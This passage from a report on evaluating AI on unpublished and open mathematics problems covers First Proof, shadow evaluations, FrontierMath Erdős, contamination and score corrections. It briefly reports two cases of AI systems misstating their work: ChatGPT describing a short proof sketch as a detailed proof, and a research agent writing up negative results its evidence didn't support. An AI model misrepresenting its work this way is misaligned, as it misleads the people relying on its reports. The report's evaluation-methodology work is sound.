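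A matching proof doesn't establish copying either. Feng's agent found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro combined with Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, later found the same one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to China's 2012 olympiad selection test. Both systems may have learned the answer in training, but the problem may also be easy enough that most solvers would find the same counterexample. One person who discussed it online in 2012 thought it was too easy for the test.

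## Problems whose solutions have not been published

An evaluator can avoid much of this work by choosing a problem with no public solution on the day of the test. The solution date *s* is then in the future, so the test satisfies the dating rule even if the agent searches the live web.

Either somebody has solved such a problem and not yet published the answer, or nobody has solved it. Graders can compare the agent's work with an unpublished answer, and the evaluator knows from it that the problem can be solved. An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak, but the evaluator needs another way to confirm a success, and a failure may mean only that the problem is too hard for everyone.

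### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the person who posed each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and no answer had appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The group posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them in advance without revealing them, and made them readable on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and the systems could use the web.

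The group had first tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They kept a question only if the models found no existing answer that the group had missed. They also wanted to find the boundary between questions the models could and couldn't solve, so a score on the final ten doesn't measure a model's success rate on ordinary lemmas.

Just before publication, the group gave the ten questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

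Questions 9 and 10 were both closely related to published work. Question 9 extends a theorem that Joe Kileel, who wrote the question, had published with colleagues in 2024. The best answer came from a prompt that told the model not to search the web, and its proof differed from Kileel's, but he notes that a model that knew the earlier paper would have had an advantage. Question 10, by Tamara Kolda, asks for an efficient way to do a calculation on incomplete data. The model's method was faster than hers, but she then searched for the technique and found its main idea in an older paper that the model hadn't cited. For question 1, a short sketch of a proof had once been on Martin Hairer's homepage. ChatGPT quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

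These cases don't prove that older material produced the two successes. Kolda looked for a source because the answer was so good, and probably nobody searched as hard for sources on the questions that the models got wrong. But even when a mathematician keeps a proof private, its main idea may already be in the literature.

Answers from outside the group are hard to score. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs as likely to be correct. The company first counted a sixth, for question 2, but withdrew it after reading the official commentary. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and, for some questions, picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training that week, so it had no fixed training cutoff. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof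 autonomously* (2026) reports that another agent produced its answers without human help, although its developers used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each question. Nature points out that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the systems.

The open week also meant that an agent with web access could have read any proofs other participants had already posted.

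### A second batch with blind referees

The organisers ran every test for the second batch themselves, under new rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They accepted only public models and harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without further human input. The organisers published the code and logs. According to Scientific American, only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter terms.

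The organisers asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no record of the conversation. Under that condition, the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Because of these tests, the organisers dropped two problems. One reduced immediately to a published result, and a model found a reference from which the answer to the other quickly followed. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

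In the main test, which ended on 1 June, the systems had internet access and could fetch papers. This carried little risk because the organisers did not release the solutions until 10 June. Thirty specialists then graded 39 answers, which were identified only by animal names. At least two specialists read each answer. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions that the referee would trust an expert to make without a second review. The table counts the editors' final decisions.

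| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | \$3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | \$4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | \$117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | \$1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The ProofCouncil harness has only nine results because repeated errors from OpenAI's service left it without an answer to problem 6. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the team that built it, compares it with GPT-5.5 Pro on the other nine. The harness solved six at about \$350 per problem, and the model alone solved four at about \$12 per problem. A lead of two problems is weak evidence that the harness is better, and a single missing result can matter in such a small test. The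 organisers published the solutions nine days after testing ended, so nobody can now repeat the run under the same conditions.

Problem 2 of First Proof is a poor example of the "genuinely novel mathematics" that *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says the test covers. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved a 1977 conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He restated the question for a different class of maps so that his published theorem wouldn't apply directly. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof, and two reused his labels for parts of the figure without citing his paper. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

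The dating rule can't detect this, because the solution to the exact question was unpublished. Adapting a known proof is a research skill, and the systems produced correct mathematics, but these three passes are weak evidence that a system could have found the central idea. Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a random process, is better evidence. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on it. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the answer essentially flawless. The other three systems failed to solve it.

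### Questions from two unpublished papers

The same approach can work in fields where a result is a whole study rather than a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The authors wrote the questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and one author of each paper later graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

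The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, \$3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and the open web to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical faults without help, but it abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results that its evidence didn't support. In both runs, it spent less than half of its model budget. A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions and failed in much the same way.

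Leaked solutions would probably have raised these scores, so the two rejections would be nearly as informative if the papers had been public. Using a question with an unpublished solution is most useful when an agent succeeds. It also lets the agent use the whole web, so restricted access can't explain a failure.

This study's two papers are too few to represent a field. Its reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the work and they had answered the same question in another way. The gap in quality was large enough that bias alone probably doesn't explain it, but a closer result would have been hard to interpret.

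Both reviewers also noted that the agent's early hypotheses were similar to their own first ideas. The agent couldn't have read the papers, which weren't public, so two researchers who start from the same question can evidently arrive at similar hypotheses. If the papers had been public, a transcript reviewer might have taken the similarity for a sign of copying.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Grading is the main difficulty with unsolved problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom handle it with formal proofs. Their 68 conjectures cover 65 of the 652 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. They took the Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures from Formal Conjectures. An automated system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem.

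The agent must prove the conjecture or its negation. It works in a sandbox with no network connection, and only the text of its Lean proof leaves the sandbox. Comparator, the checker that Yao and colleagues also used, then tests the proof in a second sandbox with a clean copy of Lean. The agent can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics preprints, none later than 2022. The lack of later papers could put the agent at a disadvantage, although the same collection made no difference to the scores in Adamczewski's earlier test on integer sequences.

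Each model had one attempt at each conjecture. The attempt ended when the model succeeded, had spent \$300 or had worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved problem 74, about graphs that are nearly bipartite, for \$218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for \$247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

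Astra's score includes a correction for underestimated costs. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test software charged its tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that ran to the \$300 limit had really spent \$545 to \$572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only the resolutions that stayed within \$300. This excluded a disproof of problem 1, a question about sets of numbers that Erdős first asked in 1931, because it had cost \$405. The correction seems fair but can't be exact, because the software showed the agent the wrong remaining budget throughout, and the agent might have paced itself differently with the right one.

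The team made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps these attempts separate from the benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
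| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The total cost exceeded \$220,000, compared with about \$20,000 for the benchmark run at its intended budget, and the extra spending produced only a few more solutions. The team completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 failed.

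A requirement for formal proof also lowers scores. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had resolved earlier in 2026. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof depended on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. An agent that found such a proof during this test would almost certainly have run out of money before producing a version that Comparator could accept.

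### How a success uses up a problem

Evaluators rely on an open problem having no existing solution, but an agent that solves the problem creates one. Once someone publishes the proof, the problem is a fair test only for models trained on earlier text. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could attempt problem 74 again if it had no access to the web.

Evaluators could delay this by keeping a proof secret, but other mathematicians want the result, and readers can't assess a claimed success without seeing the proof. Bloom has already put informal accounts of all five solutions on his website. Only two of them count towards the benchmark score, because the disproof of problem 1 in the benchmark run cost too much and Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only in the extra attempts. The team therefore used up three problems without adding to the score. One success could also use up several problems at once.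 Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find that surprising.

An open problem remains just as useful after a failed attempt, but a problem with an unpublished solution may not, because the person who knows the solution normally wants to publish it. Several contributors to First Proof's second batch were already preparing papers that contained their solutions. The organisers released all ten solutions together, including the one to problem 4, on which no system had made substantial progress.

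Later results on the same questions therefore can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch. The paper appeared in October, four months after the solutions were published. A language model, not a panel of referees, approved nine of the answers, and the tenth was a partial result that the paper also counted as a pass. Ansatz may be a better system than ProofCouncil, but comparing its ten passes with ProofCouncil's six doesn't establish that.

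A developer or evaluator who reuses published questions must again use the controls for retrospective tests. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies such controls to a different task, in which models judge whether the AI-written proofs are correct. Because the models could search the web, the researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, where the referee reports are, and checked which sites the models had visited.

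### Comparing models on the problems that remain

Epoch AI plans to run newer models on the same 68 conjectures and correct for published solutions afterwards. It would remove every conjecture resolved before a newer model's training cutoff, and compare all models on the rest. If *R* is the number of conjectures resolved before the latest cutoff among the models, each model's corrected score is

(conjectures it solved among those that remain) / (68 − *R*).

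Suppose the 17 solutions that have appeared since August include the two from Astra's benchmark run. Suppose also that a later model, whose training data ends after all 17 appeared, solves 14 conjectures.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved among the 17 removed | 2 | 11 |
| Solved among the 51 that remain | 0 | 3 |
| Score on all 68 | 2.9% | 20.6% |
| Corrected score on 51 | 0% | 5.9% |

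The later model may have solved some or all of the 11 itself, but it may also have learned their solutions in training, so the correction gives it credit only for the other three.

The rule also has the side effect of favouring newer models. It removes every conjecture Astra solved in the first run, because those solutions were then published. Only conjectures that Astra had already failed to solve remain, so its corrected score of zero was almost inevitable.

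This matters because success on a hard problem is partly luck. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one attempt out of three. Imagine a conjecture that each of two equally good models has a one in three chance of solving in a single attempt. The chance that the older model fails and the newer one succeeds is

2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 ≈ 22%.

The reverse is just as likely, but in that case the older model's proof is published before the newer model's cutoff and the conjecture drops out of the comparison. Only differences that favour the newer model remain, so on a set with many such conjectures, the newer model would appear better even though the two were equal.

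An evaluator can correct this by running the older model again on the remaining conjectures, under the same limits, and using only the new results. For 51 conjectures at \$300 each, that would cost at most \$15,300 per model. The developer would also have to keep the old model available. The plan in Epoch AI's announcement doesn't include such reruns.

The removed conjectures still provide some information about later models. Epoch AI notes that if a later model fails on a conjecture an earlier model solved, it is presumably weaker at mathematics. That inference is strong for problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved in all ten attempts, but weak for problems 548 and 571, which Astra usually failed to solve.

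The rule depends on accurate training cutoffs, and on the "open" labels having been right in August. It also needs lineage exclusion.

### Size, cost and exposure

| | First Proof, second batch | Shadow evaluations | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Grader | 30 referees | One author of each paper | A proof checker |
| Best result | 6 passes | No acceptances | 2 resolved |
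| Clean problems left for a model trained after publication | None | None | Those still unsolved |

The first two designs are small because people have to supply the questions and grade the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce and solve only a few suitable questions a year. A system that passes five of ten problems could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, even if the problems were a random sample. The organisers also had to bring specialists together for two days of grading, and they would need to repeat the grading for every new system.

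Comparator can check another proof at almost no cost, so Epoch AI can test each new model on all 68 conjectures and pay only for the attempts. The drawback is that most scores are zero. By the 3/*n* rule used for transcript checks, a model that solves none of the 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%. The four models that scored zero may therefore differ considerably in ability, and the benchmark can't rank them. Astra's lead of two conjectures would be weak evidence from a single run, but it is much stronger because Astra solved the same two in every repeated attempt and the other four models failed on both.

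Human graders can give more information about a failed attempt than a proof checker, which gives a nearly finished proof the same zero as an empty file. First Proof's referees separated answers that needed major revisions from answers with no workable strategy, and reviewers in the shadow evaluations explained where the research went wrong. Easier conjectures would spread the scores out more, but agents would also run out of unsolved ones sooner.

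To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, which is a problem mainly when the questions are unpublished. Before the first batch, the First Proof group turned off the option that let developers train on its conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The group read Google's terms as allowing the company to store conversations seen by a human reviewer for up to three years. A developer that kept a question could work on the problem before the real test, even though the question doesn't contain the answer.

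The stricter arrangement for the second batch reduced this risk but weakened the screening. GPT-5.5 Pro wasn't available without data retention, so the organisers never tried the candidate problems on it. It then received passing grades on five of the ten problems. In the main test, every problem went to at least one developer, but this did little harm because the organisers published everything days later.

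That exposure is a bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to reuse secret questions. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark has several hundred unpublished problems with short answers, and most of them remain private. Abouzaid and colleagues report that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset of the problems and their solutions. If an OpenAI model scored well on that subset, outsiders would have to rely on an assurance that nobody had used the solutions in training, which they have no way to check.

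Agents can also spread a question further than the evaluator intended. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues told the agent to send its drafts to three outside AI reviewing services, which gave each service a detailed account of the research question. One of the two original papers was still unpublished when they reported their results, so they withheld that run's detailed logs and the agent's paper. This protected the original authors' work, but readers can't check that half of the evidence until the original paper is published.

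The Erdős conjectures are already public, but an agent's proof of one is sensitive. When a hosted model finds a proof, the text passes through the developer's servers before the evaluator has checked it, which is another reason to apply lineage exclusion to that developer's later models.
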